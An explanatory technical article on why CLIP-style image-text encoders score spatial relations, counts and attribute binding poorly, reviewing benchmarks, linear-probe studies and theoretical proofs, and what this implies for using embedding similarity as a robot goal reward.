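# Why CLIP-style encoders miss spatial relations, counts and small changes of state, and what this means for scoring robot goals

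## How an image and a goal sentence become one score

A contrastive image-text encoder uses two neural networks, one to turn a picture into a list of numbers and the other to turn a sentence into a list of the same length. Training makes the two lists more similar when the sentence belongs to the picture and less similar when it does not. Comparing the lists then gives a score for how well the picture and sentence match. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. Google's SigLIP and Meta's Perception Encoder are later encoders with the same general design. People use these encoders to search photo collections, to sort pictures into classes they name in text, and, in robotics, to check whether a camera image fits a description such as "the drawer is open".

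The scores depend strongly on which objects a picture contains, and much less on how the objects are arranged, how many there are, or whether a drawer is fully open. Researchers disagree about the cause of this weakness, which affects whether a robot can use such a score to detect that it has finished.

### From patches and words to two vectors

Many current image encoders follow the Vision Transformer, introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). The network cuts a picture of $H \times W$ pixels into square patches $P$ pixels wide, which makes $HW/P^2$ patches. *SigLIP 2* (2025), for instance, cuts pictures 256 pixels square into 256 patches, each 16 pixels wide. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the network adds a learned position vector to mark where the patch came from. Attention layers then update each vector with a weighted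 mix of the others. The position vectors initially contain no information about two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn every spatial relation between patches from its training data.

The text encoder works in much the same way on tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Pooling then reduces all these vectors to one. The original Vision Transformer processes an extra learned vector alongside the patch vectors. This vector gathers information from the patches by attention, and its final value represents the whole image. CLIP does the same. SigLIP pools after the last layer, using a learned query vector to assign each patch vector $v_i$ a weight $\alpha_i$ and a small network to process the weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i v_i$. For text, CLIP keeps only the vector at the marker that ends the sentence. The single vector produced for an image or a sentence is its embedding.

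The order of the terms in a weighted sum doesn't affect the result, so pooling can preserve an object's position only if earlier layers have already encoded it in the patch vectors. Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *No Hard Negatives Required* that pooling mixes nouns and adjectives from different regions so thoroughly that their pairings are lost, though others dispute this.

The match score is the cosine similarity of the image embedding $x$ and the text embedding $y$:

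$$s(I,T)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1. If both vectors have length one, as they do from here on, it equals the dot product $x\cdot y$.

### What the training asks for

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million pictures with their accompanying text from the internet and trained CLIP's two encoders together on batches of 32,768 pairs. Within a batch every picture meets every text. That makes about a billion combinations, of which 32,768 are real pairs. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write the loss for a batch of $B$ pairs as

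$$-\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

The first term is small when picture $i$ scores higher with its own text than with the other texts in the batch, and the second is small when text $i$ scores higher with its own picture than with the other pictures. The learned scale $t$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. SigLIP instead classifies each picture-text combination separately as a real pair or not, using the term $\log\sigma(z_{ij}(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a real pair and −1 otherwise, and $b$ is a learned offset.

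Adding the same constant to every cosine does not change CLIP's loss, so a cosine of 0.3 is meaningful only in comparison with other cosines. SigLIP's offset does set a dividing line between matches and non-matches, but that line is set for web captions rather than half-finished robot tasks.

Neither formula has a term for word order or layout. The embeddings capture these only as far as they help tell the pairs in a batch apart, and Pham and colleagues argue that a list of the picture's contents is usually enough for that. Some training recipes may even work against layout. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) mirror training pictures left to right as one of several random alterations. If the caption stays the same, mirroring a photograph of a cup to the left of a plate teaches the encoder to match both layouts to the same text.

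### The score as a test of a robot's goal

A goal score measures how well the current camera image matches the goal. The simplest version is the cosine between the embedding of the image and the embedding of a goal sentence. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) used it as the reward for a simulated humanoid, with goals such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". With this method, nobody has to write a reward function or measure where the objects are. It is also fast. *Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) uses goals like "The cabinet drawer is fully open" and computes a variant that penalizes resemblance to the starting image, which takes about 5 milliseconds per frame.

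The goal can also be a picture. Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, accept a photograph of the robot's own scene, a photograph from the internet or a sketch, and in those cases the text encoder plays no part. They also define a score on changes. Let $\psi$ be the embedding, $X_0$ and $X_t$ the camera images at the start and now, and $G_0$ and $G_f$ descriptions or pictures of the starting state and the desired one. The two scores, with cosine as the measure, are

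$$\text{raw}=\cos\big(\psi(X_t),\,\psi(G_f)\big)$$

$$\text{change}=\cos\big(\psi(X_t)-\psi(X_0),\;\psi(G_f)-\psi(G_0)\big)$$

For a microwave, $G_0$ might show the door closed and $G_f$ might show it open. The subtraction is meant to remove whatever doesn't change, such as the kitchen or the colour of the door. Rocamonde and colleagues use sentences for a similar purpose. When the goal is kneeling, they write a neutral baseline ("a humanoid robot") and partly project the image embedding onto the line from the baseline to the goal, which removes some of the information unrelated to kneeling.

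A robot can use a goal score in several ways. It can pick the stored image with the highest score and steer towards that state, take the score as a reward while learning, or stop when the score passes a threshold. All of these depend on the margin, the difference in goal score between a state that meets the goal and one that nearly does. With $x^{+}$ and $x^{-}$ for the image embeddings of those two states and $g$ for the goal embedding, the margin under the raw score is

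$$m = x^{+}\cdot g - x^{-}\cdot g = (x^{+}-x^{-})\cdot g$$

In the second form, the margin can be tiny for two reasons. The image embedding may hardly move between the two states, which limits the margin because $|m|$ cannot exceed $\lVert x^{+}-x^{-}\rVert$. Or the embedding may move a good deal, but almost at right angles to $g$. The two faults need different repairs, but in both cases a shadow can affect the score more than the change the goal describes.

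### A bag of words and two pictures

The usual shorthand for the weakness is that CLIP behaves like a bag of words. Strictly, a text encoder $f$ is a bag of words if its output depends only on the multiset of words, meaning which words occur and how often:

$$f(w_1,\dots,w_n)=f(w_{\pi(1)},\dots,w_{\pi(n)})\quad\text{for every reordering }\pi$$

The simplest bag-of-words encoding is a vector of word counts, which is identical for "cat on mat" and "mat on cat". Garg and Shani (2026) use one as a baseline in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*. In CLIP's text encoder, each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it, so word order can affect the final vector. (The pseudocode that Radford and colleagues published lists an actual bag-of-words encoder as an alternative.) Calling CLIP a bag of words is therefore a claim about what training produced.

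*CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) uses "bag of words" more loosely, for any tendency to treat a picture or a text as an unordered set of concepts. Such a representation lacks binding, which means it doesn't tie each attribute or role to the right object. As a result, "red cube, blue ball" and "blue cube, red ball" get nearly the same score with any picture.

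Now take two pictures. In picture A a block stands to the left of a bowl; in picture B the bowl stands to the left of the block. The two captions contain the same four words, so a strict bag-of-words encoder gives them one and the same vector, say $y=(1,0)$. Let the image embeddings be $x_A=(0.8,\,0.6)$ and $x_B=(0.6,\,-0.8)$. The numbers are invented, but all three vectors have length one. The scores are:

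| | "block left of bowl" | "bowl left of block" |
|---|---|---|
| Picture A (block on the left) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Picture B (bowl on the left) | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Each row is a tie, and no improvement to the image encoder can break it. In each column, picture A scores 0.2 higher. This is correct when the robot is told to put the block on the left, but wrong when it is told to put the bowl on the left, so the margin there is −0.2. Scoring the change instead does not help here, because the desired change from "bowl left of block" to "block left of bowl" is $y-y=0$, and the cosine with a zero vector is undefined.

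Strictly defined, a bag of words ignores only word order, so it explains fewer failures than the shorthand suggests. It can give "the drawer is open" and "the drawer is closed" different vectors because they contain different words, and the same is true of "two mugs" and "three mugs". It must give two sentences the same vector only when they contain the same words in a different order, such as "two mugs and three plates" and "three mugs and two plates". The trouble encoders have with half-open drawers and plain counts therefore needs further explanation.

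### The group score, and why it can fall below chance

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) is a test made of sets like this one, each with two pictures and two captions that share the same words in different orders. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score of picture $i$ with caption $j$, where picture 1 belongs with caption 1 and picture 2 with caption 2. Each set gets three scores, which are either 1 or 0. The text score is 1 if each picture scores higher with its own caption than with the other caption ($s_{11}>s_{12}$ and $s_{22}>s_{21}$). The image score is 1 if each caption scores higher with its own picture than with the other picture ($s_{11}>s_{21}$ and $s_{22}>s_{12}$). The group score is 1 if all four inequalities hold, so its average over many sets is the share of sets that pass. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) swaps the names "text score" and "image score". In the table above,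 the two captions tie for each picture, so the text score is zero, which makes the group score zero too.

Chance on the group score is 1/6, or about 16.7%. The four inequalities hold only when both correct scores beat both wrong ones, which makes the correct pair the top two of the four scores. Four scores contain six possible pairs, and if the scores are independent random draws, each pair is equally likely to be the top two. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, prove the general formula for $k$ pictures and $k$ captions, $(k-1)!/(2k-1)!$, which falls to 1/60 for three of each.

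An encoder can do worse than that without being perverse. Suppose every score is a picture term plus a caption term, $s_{ij}=a_i+b_j$: some pictures score high with everything, and so do some captions. Then

$$s_{11}+s_{22}=a_1+a_2+b_1+b_2=s_{12}+s_{21}$$

But adding the two text-score inequalities gives $s_{11}+s_{22}>s_{12}+s_{21}$. The two cannot both hold, so a score of this form fails every set, while random numbers would pass one in six. Thrush and colleagues similarly interpret a group score of zero as a sign that a model always chooses one picture whatever the caption, or one caption whatever the picture.

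Real scores are rarely purely additive. Any table of four scores splits into an average, a preference $\pm a$ for one picture, a preference $\pm b$ for one caption, and an interaction $e$ that counts positively for the correct pairings and negatively for the wrong ones:

$$e=\tfrac14\,(s_{11}+s_{22}-s_{12}-s_{21})$$

The text score requires $e>|b|$, the image score requires $e>|a|$, and the group score requires both. An encoder may weakly distinguish who is left of whom, giving a small positive $e$, and still score below chance because it favors one picture more strongly, whichever caption it is given. Zhu and colleagues consider the group score too harsh for this reason and require only that $e$ be positive, a test that random scores pass half the time.

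That is a fair measure of whether any signal exists, but it suits a robot less well. The rule assumes that both pictures and both captions are available and match one to one, while a robot usually has a single goal and compares camera images. The robot's margins for the two goals are $2e+2a$ and $2e-2a$, so the picture preference helps with one task and hurts with the other by the same amount.

### Being in the vector and counting in the score

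The linear probe is the standard tool for finding out what an embedding contains. An experimenter freezes the encoder, collects embeddings with known labels (block on the left, block on the right), trains a simple classifier of the form $w\cdot x+c$ on some of them and tests it on the rest. Koishigarina and colleagues, for example, train one probe per object to predict that object's colour, separately for image and text embeddings. They put each colour-object pairing in either the training or the test data, but not both, so that the probe cannot succeed by memorising pairings.

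In the worked example, such a probe would easily separate the two pictures with $w=(0,1)$, because the second coordinate is 0.6 for picture A and −0.8 for picture B. The score against $y=(1,0)$ does not depend on that coordinate.

The text encoder gave both captions one vector, but the same tie can arise when both encoders keep the relevant information. In an example with a third coordinate, the pictures are $(0.8,\,0.6,\,0)$ and $(0.6,\,-0.8,\,0)$, and the captions are $(0.8,\,0,\,0.6)$ and $(0.8,\,0,\,-0.6)$. A probe on the image side finds the layout, and a probe on the text side finds the word order. Both captions still score 0.64 with picture A and 0.48 with picture B, because the layout is in the second coordinate and the word order is in the third, and the dot product multiplies each by zero.

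Radford and colleagues describe the text encoder as producing a linear classifier from the names of the classes. A goal sentence can therefore be seen as a linear probe of the image embedding, with weights that come from the words instead of from labelled examples. An ordinary linear probe can learn whatever direction best separates the labels, but the robot's score has to use the one direction the sentence supplies.

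A successful probe therefore shows that a property can be read from the vector, but not whether anything downstream depends on it. The interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) draws this distinction for neural networks in general. A failed probe doesn't prove that the property is absent, because the vector may encode it in a form that no linear boundary can pick out, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out. However, a cosine with a fixed goal vector is also linear, so it couldn't pick out the property in that form either.

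## The view that the embeddings lose word order and spatial relations

One explanation is that the two embeddings contain little or no information about word order and spatial relations. On this view, the text encoder turns "block left of bowl" and "bowl left of block" into nearly the same vector, and the image encoder does much the same with the two pictures. If so, a better way of comparing the embeddings would not help, because they would contain almost nothing that distinguishes the two scenes. The first evidence for this view came from three benchmarks from 2022 and 2023, on which CLIP scored close to chance while people had little trouble.

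### Three early benchmarks

Winoground came first, with 400 sets of two captions and two pictures. Four expert annotators wrote the captions by hand and chose stock photographs to match. CLIP's group score was 8.0%, about half of what random scoring achieves, while crowdworkers scored 85.5%. The results by type of swap fit the view that CLIP treats a caption as a bag of words. In 26 of the sets, the swap also changes parts of speech, as in "presenting the watch" and "watching the present", so the captions can differ in their words as well as their order. CLIP picked the right caption for both pictures in 80.8% of these sets, slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. On the 233 sets that only reorder relation words, such as verbs and prepositions, it scored 22.8%, compared with 25% for random scoring.

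Thrush and colleagues also marked the sets whose two photographs come from one series, with the same people and a similar background. CLIP's group score on those sets was zero. A robot's camera frames resemble each other at least as much as these photographs do.

Winoground is also hard for reasons other than word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an earlier analysis that found 19.5% of Winoground's sets require complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual or barely grammatical text.

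Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, built a larger and plainer test called ARO, for Attribution, Relation and Order. It has more than 50,000 cases, generated from annotated photographs in the Visual Genome dataset. Each relation case shows a picture cropped to two objects, with a true caption, such as "the horse is eating the grass", and a swapped one, "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP chose correctly 59% of the time, averaged over the 48 relations, where guessing gives 50%. It scored 49% on "to the left of" and "to the right of". Those two relations make up nearly two thirds of the relation cases, and when Garg and Shani later counted every case equally, CLIP's average fell to 51.8%.

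Even the 59% may overstate CLIP's ability. Hoehing, Rushe and Ventresque (2023), in *What's left can't be right*, point out that most relations have a usual direction. Cows stand on grass, for example, so an encoder that has learned which phrase is more common can choose correctly without using the picture. This advantage disappears for left and right, which have no usual direction. However, some of the left-right captions are ambiguous, so even a perfect encoder would lose points on them.

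The third benchmark removes most of these problems. For *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (2023), Kamath, Hessel and Chang took 820 photographs with a camera on a tripod, in sets of four that differ only in where an object is. A mug, for instance, appears on, under, left of and right of the same table. For each photograph, CLIP had to choose among four captions that differ only in the preposition.

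| Test | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Chance | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground, text score | 30.8% | 25% | 89.5% |
| Winoground, image score | 10.5% | 25% | 88.5% |
| Winoground, group score | 8.0% | 16.7% | 85.5% |
| ARO, all relations | 59% | 50% | – |
| ARO, left and right | 49% | 50% | – |
| ARO, attributes | 62% | 50% | – |
| What's Up | 31.0% | 25% | 100% |

These are early results for one of the smaller CLIP models, and a larger one did worse on What's Up, at 26.1%.

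The What's Up failure is a different kind of failure from the other two because its four captions differ in a word, the preposition, and not just in word order. Either changing the preposition barely changes the text embedding, or changing the arrangement of the objects barely changes the image embedding, or the two embeddings change in different directions.

Kamath and colleagues therefore looked at the image embeddings by themselves. If "on" corresponded to a consistent direction, then with $\mathbf{i}(\cdot)$ for the image embedding,

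$$\mathbf{i}(\text{mug on table})-\mathbf{i}(\text{mug under table})+\mathbf{i}(\text{bowl under table})$$

should lie closer to the bowl on the table than to the same bowl under, left of or right of it. This happened in 9% of 7,200 such sums, averaged over four CLIP variants. The same arithmetic worked 61% of the time for colours. The comparison is not quite even, because the team recoloured objects digitally and left the rest of the picture alone, while moving a real object also changes its shadows and what it hides. The test also looks for one direction that all objects share. An embedding could fail it and still encode where each particular object is.

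### What the training rewards

Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that an encoder can train on hundreds of millions of captions without learning what "left" means, because nothing in the training requires it. They tested this with retrieval, the task of finding the right caption for a picture among thousands. On 5,000 pictures from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with hand-written captions, CLIP ranked the right caption first 50.3% of the time. They then shuffled the words of every caption, so that "the grass is eating the horse" might become "eating the grass horse the is". CLIP still ranked the right caption first 34.1% of the time, while a random guess would succeed about once in 5,000. On Flickr30k, a smaller collection, shuffling lowered the rate from 78.4% to 58.7%.

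When the text was jumbled, CLIP lost about a third of its correct answers on COCO, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues understate such losses when they call them marginal. Some of that loss may occur because CLIP rarely saw jumbled text in training, and some because CLIP does use word order. But the words alone are enough for most of the task. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also cite Tejankar and colleagues (2021), who trained encoders on bags of words instead of captions. These encoders were not significantly worse at sorting pictures into named classes.

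CLIP's loss is a retrieval test on each batch. If no two captions in a batch contain the same words in different orders, an encoder that ignores order can still give every caption its own vector and make the loss small. Hoehing and colleagues give the example of a batch with a single picture of a tiger. The encoder can match the picture to "a tiger on the left side" from the word "tiger" alone. The word "left" matters only when the same batch also contains a tiger on the right.

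A training batch is very unlikely to contain two captions that describe the same pair of objects in opposite arrangements, because few captions mention spatial relations. Hoehing and colleagues found "left" or "right" in about one COCO caption in 500. Spatial language is even rarer in web captions. Kamath and colleagues found that only 0.2% of the captions in LAION-2B, the web collection behind an open reproduction of CLIP, contain any common spatial preposition. OpenAI has not released CLIP's own training set, but at the LAION rate, one of its batches of 32,768 would contain about 66 such captions.

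The rarity of spatial prepositions explains only part of the problem. If about 0.2% of captions contain one, 400 million captions would still include about 800,000 examples, which is plenty for learning a few dozen words. But the data lack examples that differ only in the spatial relation. Many captions are also ambiguous or predictable. "Left" may mean the viewer's left or the left of the person in the picture, and "a house above water" is easy to guess without looking at the image.

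The text embeddings match what this argument predicts. Hoehing and colleagues filled "X to the left of Y" and "X to the right of Y" with random nouns and found an average cosine similarity of 0.989 between the two sentences, compared with 0.790 between two random nouns alone. Among the open CLIP models they compared, accuracy on a standard object-recognition test rose with scale from 62.9% to 78.0%, while left-right accuracy stayed between 50.0% and 50.5%.

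If training lacks contrast, adding it should help more than adding extra examples. The evidence weakly supports this. Kamath and colleagues fine-tuned on datasets that included LAION captions chosen for their prepositions, and saw no dramatic improvement. Hoehing and colleagues used a form of hard-negative training, placing synthetic pictures of both arrangements in the same batch, and raised left-right accuracy slightly, to about 57%.

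*Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains very small CLIP-style models in an artificial world where spatial relations matter. When the captions used both "left" and "right", a text encoder with one layer failed to learn the relations, but one with two layers succeeded. CLIP's text encoder has twelve layers, so its basic design probably does not prevent it from learning left and right, though a world with few objects leaves a model far more room to represent relations than the web does.

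The incentive argument shows only what training does not require, and networks often learn more than they have to. There is a sign of this in ARO, where CLIP had to pick a COCO caption from among four jumbled versions of it and succeeded 46% of the time, against 20% for guessing. A strict bag-of-words model could not have beaten chance. How much the embeddings retain has to be measured directly.

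### What survives in the text embedding

Garg and Shani made that measurement in October 2026. They turned scene descriptions from Visual Genome into captions of up to five short sentences, such as "A walking giraffe is near a standing ostrich." Then they changed one detail in the caption and kept the picture the same. In 2,400 captions they changed a colour, such as red to blue, and in 1,491 they changed a spatial relation, such as "on" to "beneath".

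A linear probe learned to name the colour or the relation from CLIP's text vectors, using original captions only. Garg and Shani then gave it edited captions from pictures it had not met and counted how often it named the new colour or relation. Their measure subtracts chance:

$$\Pr\big[f(h(\tilde x))=\tilde y\big]-\frac{1}{K}$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the edited caption, $\tilde y$ its new label, $h$ the vector, $f$ the probe and $K$ the number of labels, which is 12 for colours and 16 for relations. Training on original captions alone prevents the probe from learning to detect the editing, so it has to identify the new relation from the same features of $h$ that it used for the old ones.

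For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on word counts. The edited word appears in the caption, so an encoder given the whole sentence should retain at least as much information as the word counts.

| What the probe reads | Colour | Spatial relation |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.332 | 0.372 |
| CLIP, at the end-of-sentence marker | 0.312 | 0.070 |
| CLIP, average over all tokens | 0.309 | 0.093 |
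| CLIP, at the edited word itself | 0.917 | 0.930 |
| Highest possible value | 0.917 | 0.938 |

CLIP thus retains 94% of the word-count signal for colour and 19% for spatial relations. The probe correctly identifies the new relation about 13% of the time from CLIP's vector and 43% of the time from the word counts. The word counts score well below the maximum because most captions mention several relations, and the counts do not show which one the label refers to.

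A caption's embedding hardly changes when the spatial relation in it does. The average cosine similarity between the embeddings of an original caption and its edited version is 0.992 for rel edits to relations and 0.943 for edits to colours. When "A light is outside a shop" became "A light is inside a shop", the probe predicted "outside" both times. On one test split, its prediction stayed the same after the edit for 86% of the relation captions and 51% of the colour captions.

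The high value at the edited word's own position shows that the encoder has the relation there but fails to carry it into the vector for the whole sentence. Averaging over all the tokens does little better than taking the last one, as CLIP does. However, the 0.930 is less impressive than it looks, because the vector at the word "beneath" starts as a code for "beneath". The result shows that the word can still be recovered from the vector, but not whether the vector encodes what is beneath what.

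To test that, Garg and Shani swapped subject and object in single sentences, so that "cat on mat" became "mat on cat". A probe on CLIP's sentence vector told the two apart 57.4% of the time, compared with 50% for word counts. Even this may overstate how much order CLIP encodes, because cats on mats are more plausible than mats on cats, and a probe can learn plausibility. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the block and the bowl, and it found slight evidence of word order in the vector.

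Garg and Shani repeated the test with a small neural network, which can detect relations that a linear probe misses. The value at the sentence vector rose only from 0.066 to 0.086 on the split they used. A larger CLIP reached 0.053 and SigLIP 0.038, so neither a wider text encoder nor a different contrastive loss removes the problem.

In a further test, which used pictures as well as captions, Garg and Shani checked whether each picture scored higher with its true caption than with an edited one. For up to 250 relation edits, the true caption scored higher only 34% of the time, compared with 61.6% for colour edits.

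If the edit left no usable trace, each caption would score higher about half the time, so lost information alone cannot explain the 34%. The more likely cause is that certain words raise a caption's score whatever the picture shows, which is the caption term described in the previous section. Hoehing and colleagues found this effect with pictures of one object to the left of another. Captions with "to the left of" and "to the right of" both scored slightly higher on average than captions with "and" or "next to". Garg and Shani took their replacements from a fixed list that always changed "near" to "far from" and never the reverse, so an effect of this kind would not average out. A robot that compares many camera images with one goal sentence largely avoids this problem, because the sentence's wording adds the same amount to every image's score.

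Two other limits matter more for robots: the probes examine only the text encoder, and the pictures never change. The results therefore do not show whether an image embedding encodes a change in an object's position. Koishigarina and colleagues dispute that the information is lost, because they could recover which colour went with which object from both image and text embeddings.

The other limit is caption length. A robot's goal is usually one sentence, whereas encoding five sentences in one vector must lose some information. When Garg and Shani kept only the edited sentence, the value for spatial relations rose to 0.487, against 0.938 for word counts, so the embedding kept 52% of the signal, compared with 98% for colour. On short descriptions written by people, the share for relations was lower, at 31%. Some of the errors are also mild. Treating near-synonyms such as "under" and "beneath"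 as one relation raised CLIP's share on the long captions from 19% to 60%. The text embedding of a goal like "the cup is beneath the shelf" therefore probably contains a weakened version of the relation and very little about which object is where.

### Whether any shared space could do better

Better captions or better training might repair all this. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that they cannot, because the fault lies in scoring by cosine between single unit vectors. They suppose perfect encoders, free to put every picture and text wherever they like on the sphere of unit vectors, and set four conditions:

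1. **Content.** A picture scores higher with the name of an object it shows than with the name of one it does not. Pictures of the same object in different colours or places are closer to each other than to pictures of another object.
2. **Attribute binding.** A red car with a black ball gets a different embedding from a black car with a red ball, and a picture of a red object scores higher with "red" than one of the same object in black.
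3. **Spatial relations.** Pictures with different arrangements get different embeddings, and pictures that share a location or a relation are closer than pictures that do not.
4. **Negation.** "Not a car" lies further from "car" than any other text does, and a picture of a car scores lower with "not a car" than with an unrelated text.

According to the paper's summary, no space can meet any two of these conditions at once. The proofs are meant to show only that a space that meets the first condition cannot meet any of the others.

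They begin with a picture of two objects, $u$ and $v$. Its embedding should be close to the embeddings of $u$ and $v$ alone and far from those of all other objects $w$. Kang and colleagues therefore choose the unit vector $z$ that maximizes

$$z\cdot\Big(\mathbf{i}(u)+\mathbf{i}(v)-\sum_{w\neq u,v}\mathbf{i}(w)\Big)
= z\cdot\Big(2\,\mathbf{i}(u)+2\,\mathbf{i}(v)-\sum_{\text{all }w}\mathbf{i}(w)\Big)$$

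If the objects are spread evenly around the sphere, the last sum is close to zero. The best $z$ then points along $\mathbf{i}(u)+\mathbf{i}(v)$, so the ideal embedding of two objects is the sum of their individual embeddings, scaled to length one.

Now let $u$ be a car and $v$ a ball. Colouring the car red must move its embedding only a little, or it would stop resembling other cars, and must move it towards the text embedding $\mathbf{t}(\text{red})$:

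$$\mathbf{i}(\text{red }u)=(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{i}(u)+p\,\mathbf{t}(\text{red})$$

The number $\delta$ is small, and $p$ depends only on $\delta$ and the angle between the object and the colour. For objects that are equally likely to be red, $p$ is the same. With $q$ as the corresponding number for black, adding the red car and the black ball gives

$$(1-\delta)\big(\mathbf{i}(u)+\mathbf{i}(v)\big)+p\,\mathbf{t}(\text{red})+q\,\mathbf{t}(\text{black})$$

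A black car and a red ball add up to the same vector as a red car and a black ball, because addition does not record which colour came with which object, so the second condition fails.

The proof for spatial relations uses three pictures. The first shows a block left of a bowl, both in the left half of the frame. The second swaps the two objects within that half, and the third shows the first arrangement in the right half. The first picture shares a location with the second and a relation with the third, so its embedding should be close to both of theirs. Let $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ be what remains of each embedding after removing the part common to all three. Kang and colleagues derive $e_1\cdot e_2=-e_1\cdot e_3$, so the first picture can be close to one of the others only if it is far from the other.

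The proof assumes one picture and one text for each concept, no more objects than the space has dimensions, and objects that never overlap in meaning. These simplifications are fair, since a space that fails in a simple world would also fail in a richer one. The proof also assumes that objects are spread evenly through the space, which is a stronger assumption and one that CLIP does not satisfy. Hoehing and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.790 between random nouns, while an even spread implies an average of zero.

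The proof's weak point is that it uses the vector that makes the gap between right and wrong scores as large as possible, while the content condition requires only that right scores be higher. That vector cannot encode anything else. But a strict inequality still holds after a small enough change to the vectors, so a space could add a small, distinct component to each pairing. This would separate the red car and black ball from the black car and red ball while keeping every content inequality true.

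The spatial proof has a similar way out. Give the left half of the frame, the right half, "block left of bowl" and "bowl left of block" four perpendicular unit vectors $\ell$, $\ell'$, $m$ and $m'$. Then

$$e_1=\ell+m,\qquad e_2=\ell+m',\qquad e_3=\ell'+m$$

and $e_1\cdot e_2=e_1\cdot e_3=1$, while $e_2\cdot e_3=0$. The first picture is close to both others, as the condition demands. Kang and colleagues exclude this solution by pushing each picture as far as possible from every text that does not fit it, which makes "left" and "right" exact opposites.

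They checked whether their result on colours withstands noise, and found that the two pairings stay almost parallel when they add random vectors. Random vectors are the wrong test, though, because training could add a component that specifically separates the pairings. The proofs on binding and spatial relations therefore do not establish that an ideal space is impossible, but they do explain why the trace of a pairing or an arrangement may be small. Training that mainly rewards content pulls the embeddings towards plain sums, which leaves little room for this information.

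Kang and colleagues also ran an experiment that does not depend on the proofs. They left CLIP frozen and skipped pooling. For each picture and caption, they computed the cosine similarity between every text token and every image patch, then trained a small convolutional network to turn the resulting 30-by-197 table into a score. After training on synthetic scenes, this network scored 62.6% on What's Up, compared with 30.5% for ordinary CLIP of the same size. Another small network, trained on the same scenes but given only the two pooled embeddings, scored 25.4%, which is chance level.

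Two details weaken what looks like direct evidence that pooling destroys the layout. The table's columns follow the order of the patches, so the network gets each patch's position whether or not CLIP's vectors encode it. The researchers also replaced the rows for words like "left of" with fixed random numbers, one pattern per word, because CLIP's own vectors for those words helped little. With the original rows, the score was 48.6%. When they swapped the convolutional network for a small transformer, which received the same full table, it scored only 29.4%. A scorer can evidently fail on this training set even when its input includes the layout, so the 25.4% does not prove that the pooled embeddings lack it.

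## The view that the information survives but the comparison ignores it

A second explanation of CLIP's weakness is that the fault lies in how its embeddings are compared. On this view, the image and text embeddings both encode which colour goes with which object, and perhaps which object is on the left, but they encode it in different directions, so the cosine between them barely changes when these details change. If so, a better way of comparing CLIP's existing outputs could fix much of the weakness without retraining the encoders.

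One formula shows where the two explanations differ. For two pictures and two captions, the interaction $e$ is the part of the four scores that favours the correct pairings, and it equals

$$e=\tfrac14\,(x_1-x_2)\cdot(y_1-y_2)=\tfrac14\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert\;\lVert y_1-y_2\rVert\,\cos\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the change in the image embedding and the change in the text embedding. If the embeddings lose the arrangement, at least one of these changes has a length close to zero. If the embeddings keep the arrangement but the comparison ignores it, neither length is close to zero and $\theta$ is close to 90 degrees.

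Swapping "left" for "right" in a caption changes its text embedding only slightly. Hoehing and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.989 between "left" and "right" captions, which makes $\lVert y_1-y_2\rVert$ about 0.15, where the maximum is 2. A change this small can still be fully readable if it always points in the same direction, which is what a linear probe tests.

### What separate probes recover

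Koishigarina and colleagues ran the main experiment on colours. They rendered 5,000 simple scenes in the style of CLEVR, a synthetic dataset of geometric shapes. Each scene had two different shapes (cube, sphere or cylinder), each in one of eight colours, and a caption such as "red cube and blue sphere". They also used PUG:SPAR, a set of computer-generated pictures of oddly coloured animals. An animal's colour in PUG:SPAR depends on which side of the picture it is on, so they made a second set, PUG:SPARE, without that link.

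CLIP chose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped, while the linear probes predicted each object's colour from one embedding alone. The last column of the table covers a repair described next.

| Test scenes | CLIP picks the right caption | Probe on image embedding | Probe on text embedding | Right caption after a learned linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 58% | 96% | 100% | 95% |
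| PUG:SPAR | 53% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| PUG:SPARE | 50% | 95% | 100% | 94% |

CLIP's accuracy is little better than chance, while the probes are nearly perfect on both sides. The gap is real, but smaller than the paper's baseline suggests, which is 12% for a blind guess among eight colours. A probe that detected only which two colours were in the scene, and not which object had which, could guess between them and be right half the time. On CLEVR it would be right about 56% of the time, because the two objects sometimes share a colour.

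To check this, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders from scratch only to list the colours in a scene. Probes on these encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for text. A pure list of colours would allow far less than 85%, so the text encoder must have kept many pairings it wasn't trained to keep. CLIP's 100% on text is therefore weak evidence that CLIP is special. The image result is more convincing, since CLIP reached 96% and the colour-trained encoder 66%.

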